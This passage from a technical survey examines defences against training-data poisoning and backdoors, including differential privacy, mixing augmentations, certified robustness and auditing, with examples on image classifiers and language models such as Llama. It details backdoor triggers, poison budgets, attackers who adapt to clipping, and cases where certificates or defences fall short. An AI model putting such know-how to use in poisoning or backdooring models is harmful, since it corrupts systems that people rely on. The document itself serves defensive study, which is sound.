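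Borgnia and colleagues compared DP-SGD with augmentation against only one attack, *Witches' Brew*, and did not test DP-SGD against this backdoor. *Witches' Brew* uses no trigger. It slightly alters 1% of the training images to make the model misclassify one chosen image. With ordinary training, the model was 92.08% accurate and the attack succeeded in 90% of runs.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
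|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 91.33% | 77% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 81.62% | 1% |
| Mixup of two images | 91.50% | 45% |
| Mixup of four images | 87.45% | 5% |
| CutMix | 91.62% | 75% |

Mixing four images stopped almost as many attacks as the heavier noise and lost less than half as much accuracy. CutMix did little against this attack, although it was the better defence against the patch, so success against one attack is weak evidence that a defence will work against another.

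This comparison is also unfair to DP-SGD. *DP-InstaHide* explains in its appendix that the version tested clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole. The network used batch normalisation, which makes every example's output depend on the others in its batch, so there was no separate gradient for each example to clip. The training therefore lacked both DP-SGD's privacy guarantee and its limit on each poisoned example's influence. CutMix and properly clipped DP-SGD were not tested on the same backdoor in any of these experiments.

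### A privacy guarantee from mixing

CutMix and mixup alone give no privacy guarantee. An earlier method, InstaHide, was meant to hide training images by mixing them and flipping the signs of random pixels, but other researchers soon broke it. Borgnia and colleagues replaced the flipping with Laplace noise and could then prove a privacy guarantee.

If the program averages $w$ images, replacing one of them changes the average by only $1/w$ as much as it changes the image. The same noise therefore hides it better. Let $N$ be the number of training images, $M$ the number of mixtures and $b$ the scale of the noise, with the images scaled so that no two are more than 1 apart in total pixel difference. The theorem then gives

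$$\varepsilon = M \ln\!\left(1 - \frac{w}{N} + \frac{w}{N}\,e^{1/(wb)}\right) \le \frac{M}{wb} .$$

The formula is the larger of two similar expressions in the theorem. The simpler bound on the right is inversely proportional to $w$, hence the paper's claim that mixing $w$ images makes the guarantee at least $w$ times as strong.

The guarantee is still very weak at the noise levels used. Noise of scale $b = 16/255$, together with another strong augmentation, completely stopped the *Witches' Brew* attack. But at that scale, with four-way mixing and 50,000 mixtures of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 210$. Fresh mixtures in each of 40 epochs would raise $\varepsilon$ above 8,000. The real figure would be far higher, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and two images can differ by much more than 1 in total.

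So the privacy theorem does not explain the protection, much as with DP-SGD at very low noise. Borgnia and colleagues report that the theorem predicts surprisingly well which combinations of mixing and noise resist the attack. But all their experiments with added noise used *Witches' Brew*, and their backdoor tests used augmentation alone.

### How dedicated defences fare

Most backdoor defences are unrelated to privacy. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, few tried clean-label attacks, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes.

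They then ran 16 defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments. None of the 16 used private training, though Du and colleagues' paper on differential privacy is among the 183 papers. So there is still no large, standardised comparison of DP-SGD or PATE with dedicated backdoor defences.

The results do show roughly how much those alternatives reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, four undefended networks averaged about 80% accuracy on clean data. PDB, which plants the defender's own harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, lowered the average to 71.6% even with no attack present. NAD, which retrains a finished model to erase the trigger, lowered it to 68.3%. These were two of the better defences, and both still left average ASRs between 20% and 37% when the data was poisoned.

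Metasift, which searches for a clean subset of the training data, kept about 71% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with an attack success rate near zero, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 12%. Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings. They acknowledge that some defences might do better with other settings, but a real defender may have no basis for choosing them. DP-SGD's loss of 2.6 points looks modest by comparison, although it comes from an easier dataset and a single type of attack.

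Razmi and colleagues' study would not meet the review's recommendations. It used two small datasets, one visible patch and no adaptive attacker, and did not report how the defences affect a model trained on clean data. It did report training times, which most studies do not.

### The accuracy cost in 2025 and 2026

For image classifiers, the older figures above are still the most relevant. DP-SGD lost 2.6 points of accuracy when it trained only the last layers of a network already trained on public photographs. Borgnia and colleagues' noisier network, trained from scratch, lost more than ten and still had no proper guarantee. Starting from public data helps because the network has less to learn during private training.

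The same is true of language models. In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, on four classification tasks. They first looked for a few directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights most, then trained and added noise only along those. With 32 directions instead of 125 million, the noise vector is about 2,000 times shorter. The table gives accuracy in percent, with $\varepsilon = 4$ for all the private runs.

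| Training | SST-2 | IMDb | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.1 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| DP-SGD, all weights | 75.9 | 78.9 | 60.0 | 33.5 |
| DP-SGD, LoRA weights only | 88.8 | 88.9 | 80.5 | 43.3 |
| Few directions, found without privacy | 93.2 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| Few directions, found privately | 78.9 | 86.0 | 65.7 | 35.8 |

The method nearly matches the accuracy of ordinary training, but only when the search for directions is not differentially private. If that search uses the private data, the overall privacy guarantee no longer holds. Making the search private as well removes most of the accuracy gain, and on MNLI, which has three classes, the model does little better than guessing.

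Zheng and colleagues recommend finding the directions on a similar public dataset. Accuracy was 90.1% on SST-2 using IMDb's directions and 90.9% on IMDb using SST-2's. This keeps the guarantee intact but lowers accuracy by three to five points. Public data might also matter for backdoors, because a search on poisoned data could pick out the direction that the trigger needs, though they did not test this.

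A larger model may lose less accuracy. In Waheed and colleagues' backdoor experiment, a three-billion-parameter Llama model lost under two points of accuracy on SST-2 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and about six at $\varepsilon = 1$.

Training a language model privately from the start involves far greater trade-offs. Google trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models, and at its release in September 2025 it was the largest open model trained privately from scratch. *Google researchers released VaultGemma, an open weights model redacting personal information* compares it with two models trained without privacy, a Gemma 3 model with the same number of parameters and GPT-2 from 2019.

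| Test | VaultGemma | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39% | 48% | 61% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11% | 6% | 40% |

HellaSwag offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%. Google's *VaultGemma 1B* model card reports 26.45% on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions that also mostly have four options. The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* puts the model roughly level with non-private ones from about five years earlier. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, private training also needs much larger batches and more computation, which raises its cost.

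Differentially private training is currently practical for fine-tuning but mostly not for pretraining. A developer can use DP-SGD to defend against poisoned data in a fine-tuning dataset, with a loss of a few points of accuracy, but this does not remove a backdoor the model already learned from web data during pretraining.

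## Certificates: proofs for individual predictions

A defender who can train many models can also use private training to get a proof about a single prediction. This proof, called a certificate, guarantees that the predicted label for a particular input would have been the same if an attacker had added or removed up to $R$ training examples, whatever those examples contained.

### From a vote to a proof

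Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used the noisy sampling in DP-SGD to produce such certificates. The general method has five steps:

1. Train many models with DP-SGD on the same data, each with its own random batches and noise.
2. Classify the input with every model and count the votes for each class.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit $p_1$ on how often training produces a model that picks the leading class, and an upper limit $p_2$ for the runner-up.
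4. Use the privacy guarantee to work out how far $p_1$ could fall and $p_2$ could rise if $R$ training examples changed.
5. If the leading class would still be ahead, the prediction has a certificate for $R$ changes.

In Deep Partition Aggregation, each poisoned example is in only one model's training data. Here every model trains on all the data, including any poisoned examples, and the proof relies on DP-SGD's noise to limit how much a few examples can shift the votes.

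The calculation is simplest in Gaussian differential privacy, where a single number $\mu$ describes the guarantee for one example. The label is safe if

$$R\mu < \tfrac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\mu$ is about 0.27. If $p_1$ is 95% and $p_2$ is 5%, the right-hand side is about 1.64, so the certificate covers six changes.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited certificate, because it doesn't prove that every possible training run would agree. If all of 1,000 models choose "ship", we can be 99.9% confident only that at least 99.3% of training runs would do so. At $\varepsilon = 1$, that is enough to certify the prediction against nine changes to the training data. Training 10,000 models would raise the number to 11.

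### An error in counting the poison

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported guarantees more than twice as large as those of earlier methods, but their analysis contained an error, which Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues correct in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. DP-SGD clips each gradient separately, so $R$ poisoned examples in the same batch can change the sum of the gradients by up to $R$ times the clipping norm $C$. The 2023 analysis accounted for the higher chance that a batch contains a poisoned example, but it still bounded the total change by $C$.

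For example, if ten of 50,000 examples are poisoned and batches average 128 examples, about 2.5% of batches contain poison. The 2023 analysis treated each of these batches as if it held one poisoned example. The corrected version treats each as if it held all ten, which is safe but very pessimistic, since about 99% of them hold exactly one. Saxena and colleagues therefore also developed a tighter analysis that uses the actual probability of each number of poisoned examples. The claimed doubling of the guarantees needs to be recalculated, since it rested at least partly on the faulty step.

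### The trigger also changes the test image

A certificate against poisoning compares two training sets on the same input, but a backdoor attacker also changes the input. For example, a certificate for a clean picture of a ship doesn't apply to the same picture with a patch in the corner, because the models may vote differently on the patched picture.

As with Deep Partition Aggregation, the defender can recount the votes on the patched image. This works for a patch of any size, but the defender can't do it in advance without knowing the trigger. To prove in advance what share of triggered images will get the right label, the defender needs one certificate that covers both the poisoned training data and the altered test image.

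Randomized smoothing covers the change to the test image. The program makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel, and returns the most common label. Let $d$ be the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The label is safe if

$$\frac{d}{s} < \tfrac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

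This rule has the same form as the one for poisoned examples, with $d/s$ in place of $R\mu$, because a noisy copy of an image is itself a differentially private release of that image.

Smoothing can also be applied to training data. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes training many models on randomly flipped labels to certify predictions against an attacker who flips labels. For backdoors, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the approach was possible in theory but existing types of noise had limited effect.

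### RAB: noise on the training images

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, made the first extensive tests. They added noise to the training images, trained a model on the result, and repeated this 1,000 times for MNIST and for CIFAR-10. For ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, they trained 200 models. If the attacker adds a trigger of size $d$ to $r$ training images, the prediction has a certificate when

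$$d < \frac{s}{2\sqrt{r}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

The table gives their results for a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1. The last two columns cover only triggered images that fooled an ordinary model.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images correct | Triggered images correct with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
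| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly, but the trigger was also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a trigger of size 0.1 changes one pixel by a tenth of its range, while the bright pixel in *BadNets* has size 1. With the noise that Weber and colleagues used for MNIST ($s = 0.5$), even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies a prediction against a trigger of size 1 only if the trigger is in no more than one training image. Weber and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 0.1% of the training set, or 60 images for MNIST.

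The guarantee covers only part of a normal backdoor attack. It compares the poisoned training set with one that has the same labels but no trigger, so the attacker's wrong labels are present in both. It also compares predictions on the same triggered image, so it doesn't prove that adding the trigger leaves the prediction unchanged. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which improves on partition-based certificates, notes that this kind of smoothing needs strong assumptions about the attacker.

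Weber and colleagues also tried RAB with differentially private networks, reasoning that more stable models should give more consistent votes. They saw no significant improvement in certified accuracy, the share of test images that get both a correct label and a large enough certificate. Private training only changed the models that voted, and the proof did not use the privacy guarantee.

### One guarantee for training and prediction

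Saxena and colleagues use differential privacy in their proof. Their attacker can add or remove up to $R$ training examples, with any content and any labels, and can also change the test image by up to $d$. The defender trains with DP-SGD and adds Gaussian noise to the test image. The certificate has to combine the randomness from training with the randomness from the test image noise, and the two behave differently.

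Saxena and colleagues do this with privacy profiles. The privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ of a method gives the smallest $\delta$ for which the method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at each $\varepsilon$. It contains the same information as the curve that Dong, Roth and Su use, but existing software can combine the profiles of several random steps numerically. Saxena and colleagues work out one profile for training, with $R$ changed examples counted as one step, and another for the noise on the image, then combine the two.

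The certificate follows from the definition of privacy in a few steps. Let $P(A)$ be the probability of some outcome $A$ without the attack and $Q(A)$ its probability with the attack. The definition gives $P(A) \le e^{\varepsilon}Q(A) + \delta(\varepsilon)$, which rearranges to

$$Q(A) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\left(P(A) - \delta(\varepsilon)\right).$$

This is true for every $\varepsilon$, so the defender can use the one that gives the highest lower bound. Suppose that "ship" leads and "plane" is second. Applying the inequality to the outcome "ship" gives the lowest probability to which ship can fall. Applying it to the outcome "anything but plane", which has a probability of at least $1 - p_2$, gives the lowest probability of avoiding plane, and therefore the highest probability of plane. Ship must still win if

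$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\left(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) > 1 .$$

This is the condition in their Theorem 4.1, for one type of attack. An attacker with $R = 10$ changes could make ten additions, nine additions and one removal, and so on, for a total of eleven types of attack. Each type has its own profile, and the condition must hold for all of them. Merging the profiles by taking the largest $\delta$ at each $\varepsilon$ would be simpler, but it would give a weaker certificate because the merged profile would describe an attacker stronger than any of the eleven.

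### Partitions with noise on the test image

The same framework can replace DP-SGD with Deep Partition Aggregation. To treat the vote as a random process, imagine choosing one of the $N$ separately trained models at random and using its label. An attacker with $R$ changes controls at most $R$ of the models. If the noise on the test image has the profile $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$, the combined profile for $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is

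$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon) .$$

With probability $R/N$, the attacker controls the randomly chosen model, and there is no protection. Otherwise, the model is clean and only the change to the image matters.

With $N = 100$ models and $R = 10$ changes, $\delta_c(\varepsilon) = 0.1 + 0.9\,\delta_b(\varepsilon)$. If the trigger is half as large as the standard deviation of the noise, $\delta_b(1)$ is about 0.007 and $\delta_c(1)$ is about 0.106. Raising $\varepsilon$ cannot bring $\delta_c$ below 0.1. This would be useless as a privacy guarantee, because it allows a 10% chance of complete failure, but it can still protect a prediction that wins by a wide margin.

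Suppose that, before the attack, 80% of the votes across all models and noisy copies go to ship and 10% go to plane. The next table shows how far the attack could shift these shares.

| Trigger size divided by noise | Lowest share for ship | Highest share for plane | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trigger) | 70% | 20% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 54% | 31% | Yes |
| 1 | 37% | 47% | No |

In the first row, the attacker moves ten votes from ship to plane, as in the ordinary margin rule. A small trigger reduces the remaining lead, and a larger one could eliminate it.

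### DP-SGD compared with partitions

Saxena and colleagues tested their certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. For DP-SGD, they used a noise multiplier of 3, a clipping norm of 1 and batches of 128, mostly for eight epochs. For partitioning, they used 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and up to 200 on MNIST. They report that privacy profiles gave higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than the earlier type of analysis.

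They found that at these settings, the noise in DP-SGD behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise, which makes it easy to estimate what a certificate can cover. For eight epochs on CIFAR-10, $\mu$ is about 0.048 per poisoned example, which corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 0.15$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The next table uses that value to compare DP-SGD to a method that uses 100 partitions, when both give the same vote shares and the test image is unchanged. It shows calculated limits, not measured accuracy.

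| Leading class | Runner-up | Changes covered, DP-SGD | Changes covered, 100 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 11 | 19 |
| 80% | 10% | 22 | 34 |
| 95% | 2% | 38 | 46 |
| 99% | 1% | 48 | 48 |

Partitioning gives a stronger guarantee than DP-SGD for the same votes, unless the vote is nearly unanimous. But the two methods will produce different votes. Each DP-SGD model learns from all 50,000 images, while each partition model learns from 500, so DP-SGD models may agree more often on difficult images. The heavy noise in DP-SGD works against this by making each model less accurate.

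Longer training also weakens the DP-SGD certificate, since the poison can influence the model at every step. When 1,000 models all agree, the certificate can cover about 50 changes after eight epochs of training and about 38 after 15. Partition certificates don't depend on training length, and with 200 partitions they can cover up to 99 changes.

A DP-SGD certificate based on 1,000 models needs about 1,000 times as much training as one based on 100 partition models. Saxena and colleagues trained DP-SGD on 50 randomly altered copies of each image, which improves accuracy, so one CIFAR-10 model processed about 20 million images in eight epochs. All 100 partition models together processed at most the same number, even if every one ran for the full 400 epochs allowed. Saxena and colleagues point out that the training happens before deployment and that many machines can share it. *FullCert* (2024)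 instead provides a deterministic certificate that covers training and prediction together.

Training many models also weakens the privacy guarantee. If a defender released 1,000 models trained on the same data at $\varepsilon \approx 0.15$ each, the total privacy loss would be about $\varepsilon = 7$. The certificate would remain valid, because it depends only on how one training run responds to a change in the training data. But the people in the dataset would lose the strong privacy protection that a single run provides.

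### Small triggers and visible patches

When the attacker also changes the test image, the certificate covers fewer poisoned examples. Under the Gaussian approximation, the effects of the poison and the trigger combine like the two short sides of a right triangle:

$$\sqrt{(R\mu)^2 + (d/s)^2} < \tfrac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

In one set of MNIST experiments, Saxena and colleagues used noise of 0.2 and a trigger that changes the test image by 0.2. If the leading class has 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, a certificate from eight epochs of DP-SGD covers about 29 poisoned examples when the test image is unchanged and about 18 when it contains the trigger.

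A trigger of size 0.2 is far smaller than the patches in most backdoor experiments. At the same noise level, the certificate cannot cover even the single bright pixel from *BadNets*, even with no poisoned examples and 1,000 unanimous models. The 4-by-4 colour patch that Razmi and colleagues used can have a size of up to 6.9, if it turns black pixels white. To cover that patch, the noise on each pixel would need a standard deviation of about 2.8, nearly three times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise a ship under that much noise.

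The distance measure causes much of this problem. It adds up changes over all pixels, so it suits faint changes spread across an image better than a strong change in one corner. The partition formula works with any type of randomness on the test image, so someone could combine it with a method designed for patches, but Saxena and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise.

They also considered an attacker who slightly changes up to $R$ training images instead of adding whole examples. Here the defender adds noise to the training images as well as to the gradients. If the change is small compared with the noise, a noisy poisoned image is often identical to one the clean image could have produced, in which case the poison has no effect. When the change equals the noise's standard deviation, only about 38% of the original $\delta$ remains at each training step. For a bright pixel under noise with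 a standard deviation of 0.2, the figure is 99%, so the extra noise hardly helps.

### Certified numbers and observed numbers

Private models have withstood far more poison in experiments than certificates can cover. The next table compares attacks that failed, or nearly failed, with the most poison a certificate could cover at the same privacy level. For DP-SGD, the last column assumes that 1,000 models all make the same prediction and that $\delta = 10^{-5}$. It counts added examples, and altering an existing example may count as two changes.

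| Experiment | Poisoned examples withstood | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ | 67 | 1 |
| Llama, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$ | 67 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$ | 500 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 PATE teachers without noise | About 400 | 99 |
| MNIST, DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.1 | 3,000 | 0 |

The gap arises partly because each experiment tested a fixed trigger, while a certificate covers every possible set of $R$ examples, including sets designed by an attacker who knows exactly how training works. Like the group privacy bound, a certificate also does not account for the counteracting effect of clean images.

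For Llama at $\varepsilon = 8$, the simple trigger needed about 673 poisoned records to work half the time, but the privacy guarantee can rule out success only when the attacker adds a single record. An attacker who designs the poison around DP-SGD might need far fewer.

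## Attackers who adapt to private training

In most backdoor experiments so far, the attacker chose a fixed patch or phrase and ignored clipping and noise. Some privacy researchers have designed poison specifically for DP-SGD, but they use it to audit private training by measuring how much a few examples can actually change a model.

### Measuring ε with poisoned data

Group privacy limits how far $k$ poisoned examples can raise the probability of any outcome. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea turned this round in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. Suppose that $k$ poisoned examples raise the probability that a trained model passes some test from $p_0$ to $p_1$. With $\delta = 0$, the training method's $\varepsilon$ must then satisfy

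$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} .$$

For example, an auditor trains 500 models on clean data and 500 on the same data with four poisoned examples added. The test comes out positive for 5% of the clean models and 30% of the poisoned ones. The ratio is 6, which gives an estimated $\varepsilon$ of $(\ln 6)/4 \approx 0.45$. Because both percentages are estimates, the auditor replaces 30% with its lowest plausible value (24.8%) and 5% with its highest (8.1%). This gives an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.28, with 99% confidence. If the developer had promised $\varepsilon = 0.2$, there must be a mistake in the proof or the code. A low result wouldn't prove that the promise holds, because a better attack might have given a higher one.

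The number of training runs also limits the result. Even if all 500 poisoned models pass the test and none of the clean ones do, the audit can only show that $\varepsilon$ is at least $4.54/k$.

Jagielski and colleagues audited small models on three datasets, including a version of Fashion-MNIST with only T-shirts and trousers. They tested an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner, and poison chosen to account for clipping. On Fashion-MNIST, the adapted poison gave values of $\varepsilon$ 3.84 times as high on average. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary backdoor never had a measurable effect, but the adapted poison did.

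The table shows results from using the adapted poison on a small neural network trained on Fashion-MNIST with a clipping norm of 1. The training runs in the middle column all started from the same weights, while those in the right-hand column each started from new random weights, as is usual.

| Proven $\varepsilon$ | Measured $\varepsilon$, same starting weights | Measured $\varepsilon$, random starting weights |
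|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| Infinite (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

With no noise and the same starting weights, the auditors could tell poisoned models from clean ones every time. Random starting weights hid most of the evidence of poisoning, although the usual proofs for DP-SGD don't account for them. With random starting weights and no noise, the measured $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.10 at a clipping norm of 0.5 to 0.79 at a norm of 2. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% in every case, so two models with the same proven $\varepsilon$ and similar accuracy can differ widely in how strongly poison affects them.

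### A trace is not a working backdoor

These results suggest that tests with standard triggers overstate the protection. A few poisoned examples designed for clipping could change a model in a way that the auditors detected every time, but a defender who tested only the white square would conclude that poisoning hardly affects a model trained with clipping.

However, an auditor can succeed with a much smaller effect on the model than an attacker needs. The test only checks whether the model's output on the poisoned input crosses some threshold. Suppose that clean models give the attacker's label a probability of about 1.0% on that input, and poisoned models give it about 1.4%. If these probabilities hardly vary between runs, the auditor can separate the two groups perfectly and report the highest possible $\varepsilon$. Every model still classifies the input correctly, so the poison fails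 as an attack.

A backdoor attacker also needs the trigger to work on new images of the base class, while the auditor only needs to detect an effect on inputs chosen in advance. The audits therefore don't measure how many well-designed examples an attacker would need to plant a working backdoor despite DP-SGD, but they show that the number could be lower than experiments with white squares suggest.

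### Audits have come close to the proven limit

In 2020, the best measured values on Fashion-MNIST were still only an eighth to a quarter of the proven ones. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much closer by choosing the worst possible starting weights. At a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10, they measured 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training records, and 6.48 and 4.96 with the full datasets. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, report that audits now come within about 30% of the proven value under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker, and that a single planted example can be enough. Audits that train only one model take less computation but are looser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*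 (2025) reports that their best result for DP-SGD is about 4.5 at a proven $\varepsilon$ of 8.

DP-SGD has withstood more poisoning in experiments than it can be proved to withstand. For a single worst-case example, the audits have mostly ruled out the explanation that DP-SGD is far more private than its $\varepsilon$ suggests. It more likely resisted hundreds of poisoned images because the particular attacks used simple patches, which had to compete with many clean images of the same class. The audits are also harsher than most real attacks, since an attacker who can only poison data can't choose the starting weights. A developer who fine-tunes a model downloaded from a stranger has less reason to rely on that limit, because the stranger may have chosen the weights.

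Modi and colleagues also propose a filter that scores each example using the privately trained model and drops the most suspicious ones. They prove that this leaves the guarantee of DP-SGD unchanged. Other filters for poisoned examples tend to fail when less than about 1% of the data is poisoned, which makes them useless against a single planted example. In the main audits, the new filter brought the measured $\varepsilon$ close to zero with little loss of accuracy. It also lowered the measured $\varepsilon$ for examples designed to evade it. They warn that a measured $\varepsilon$ is not a guarantee, since someone may invent a stronger audit. They measured privacy, not the success of backdoors, so the filter might still miss a large group of similar triggered images.

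### Private training with many participants

Attackers have more freedom in federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server each round. A malicious participant controls the update as well as the data, so they can exaggerate the update's effect on the model. The server can't inspect the data for triggers because it never receives that data.

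Either the server or the participants can add the noise. In central differential privacy, the server clips each participant's update and adds noise to the combined result. The guarantee covers a whole participant because clipping limits the entire update, however many examples went into it. In local differential privacy, participants add noise before they send anything, so they don't have to trust the server with their exact updates. In the local version most relevant here, each participant runs DP-SGD on their own data, and the guarantee covers one training record.

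Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, explain when to protect all of a participant's data and when to protect single records. A phone usually holds one person's data, so the whole phone needs protection, while a hospital holds many patients' records, so the natural unit is one record. They also point out that local noise adds up. If 100 participants each add as much noise as the server would have added once, the total is ten times as large.

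In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro tested both kinds of differential privacy against backdoors. They divided EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, among 2,400 participants and used 24 per round, including one attacker whose trigger was a single white pixel. For CIFAR-10, they had 100 participants and used ten per round. The attacker there labelled red cars as cats, without adding a patch to the images. Each table cell gives main-task accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in percent.

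| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 / 88 | 84 / 90 |
| Central, $\varepsilon$ = 3 and 2.8 | 78 / 6 | 78 / 8 |
| Central, $\varepsilon$ = 8 and 6 | 83 / 38 | 82 / 48 |
| Local, $\varepsilon$ = 3 and 2.5 | 62 / 10 | 67 / 10 |
| Local, $\varepsilon$ = 7.5 and 7 | 82 / 47 | 79 / 43 |

With $\varepsilon$ near 3, both kinds of noise cut the attack success rate to 10% or less, but central noise reduced accuracy much less. With the larger privacy budgets, the attack still worked more than a third of the time.

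Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping alone, but on EMNIST this depends on the clipping norm. Clipping at a norm of 5 left an attack success rate of 37%, while clipping at 3 reduced it to 7% and kept accuracy at around 90%. Central noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ gave almost the same protection, but accuracy was 12 points lower. On this dataset, the noise added little protection against the backdoor, though it was worth adding for privacy because it reduced privacy attacks that clipping barely affected.

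Their result for Sentiment140, the dataset of tweets, is weaker than the drop in ASR suggests. Central noise at $\varepsilon = 2.2$ cut the ASR from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 55%, which is barely better than guessing between the task's two classes.

They also increased the number of attackers. Ten of 100 EMNIST participants were malicious, and all 100 trained in every round. Central noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ lowered the ASR from 67% to 20%, even though group privacy guarantees no protection against that many attackers. It also lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

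### Certificates against malicious participants

Xie, Long and colleagues worked out what central noise can guarantee in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. Let $a$ be the average confidence in the leading class over many private training runs, and $b$ the average confidence in the runner-up. The prediction can't change as long as the number of malicious participants is below

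$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{a\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{b\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta} .$$

On the task of telling zeros from ones in MNIST, with 200 participants, their best setting was $\varepsilon = 0.63$. The model was 97% accurate on clean data, and the certificates covered up to about four malicious participants. They could not cover more because, with $\delta = 0.0029$, $K$ is only 4.5 even if the model is always completely certain. Their $\delta$ was this large because they set it according to the number of participants, which was small. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the limit would be nine, though reaching that guarantee would take more noise.

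A smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't always help. It makes the factor in front of the logarithm larger, but the extra noise makes the model's predictions less certain, which brings $a$ and $b$ closer together. On CIFAR-10 restricted to planes and birds, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15. Certificates also covered fewer attackers when the data varied more between participants, as it usually does in practice.

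A certificate can cover far more images when it counts participants instead of examples. On MNIST at $\varepsilon \approx 0.4$, certificates for participants covered about five attackers, with roughly 1,250 images between them by the paper's count, while certificates for single examples covered about 12 images.

These certificates, like others from private training, use up privacy budget. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ each, so the total privacy loss is $\varepsilon = 630$ if the losses add up.

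### Who adds the noise

All these guarantees assume that someone clips the updates and adds the noise. Under central differential privacy, the server does both, so it still clips whatever update a malicious participant sends. Under local differential privacy, participants do this themselves, so a malicious one can skip both steps.

Naseri and colleagues found that when only the honest participants used local noise, the backdoor worked better than it had with no defence. Differential privacy restricts what the honest participants can contribute, so those who ignore the restriction have more influence over the shared model. The model's accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 76% in a test with 30 attackers among 100 EMNIST participants.

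*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) had found a more general form of this problem in simpler systems that collect statistics, and illustrates it with randomised response. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each person's device sends the true answer with probability 55% and the opposite with probability 45%. This gives strong privacy, with an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2. Even if everyone's answer changed from no to yes, the share of "yes" messages would rise only from 45% to 55%, so the server has to multiply any difference from 45% by ten to estimate the true share.

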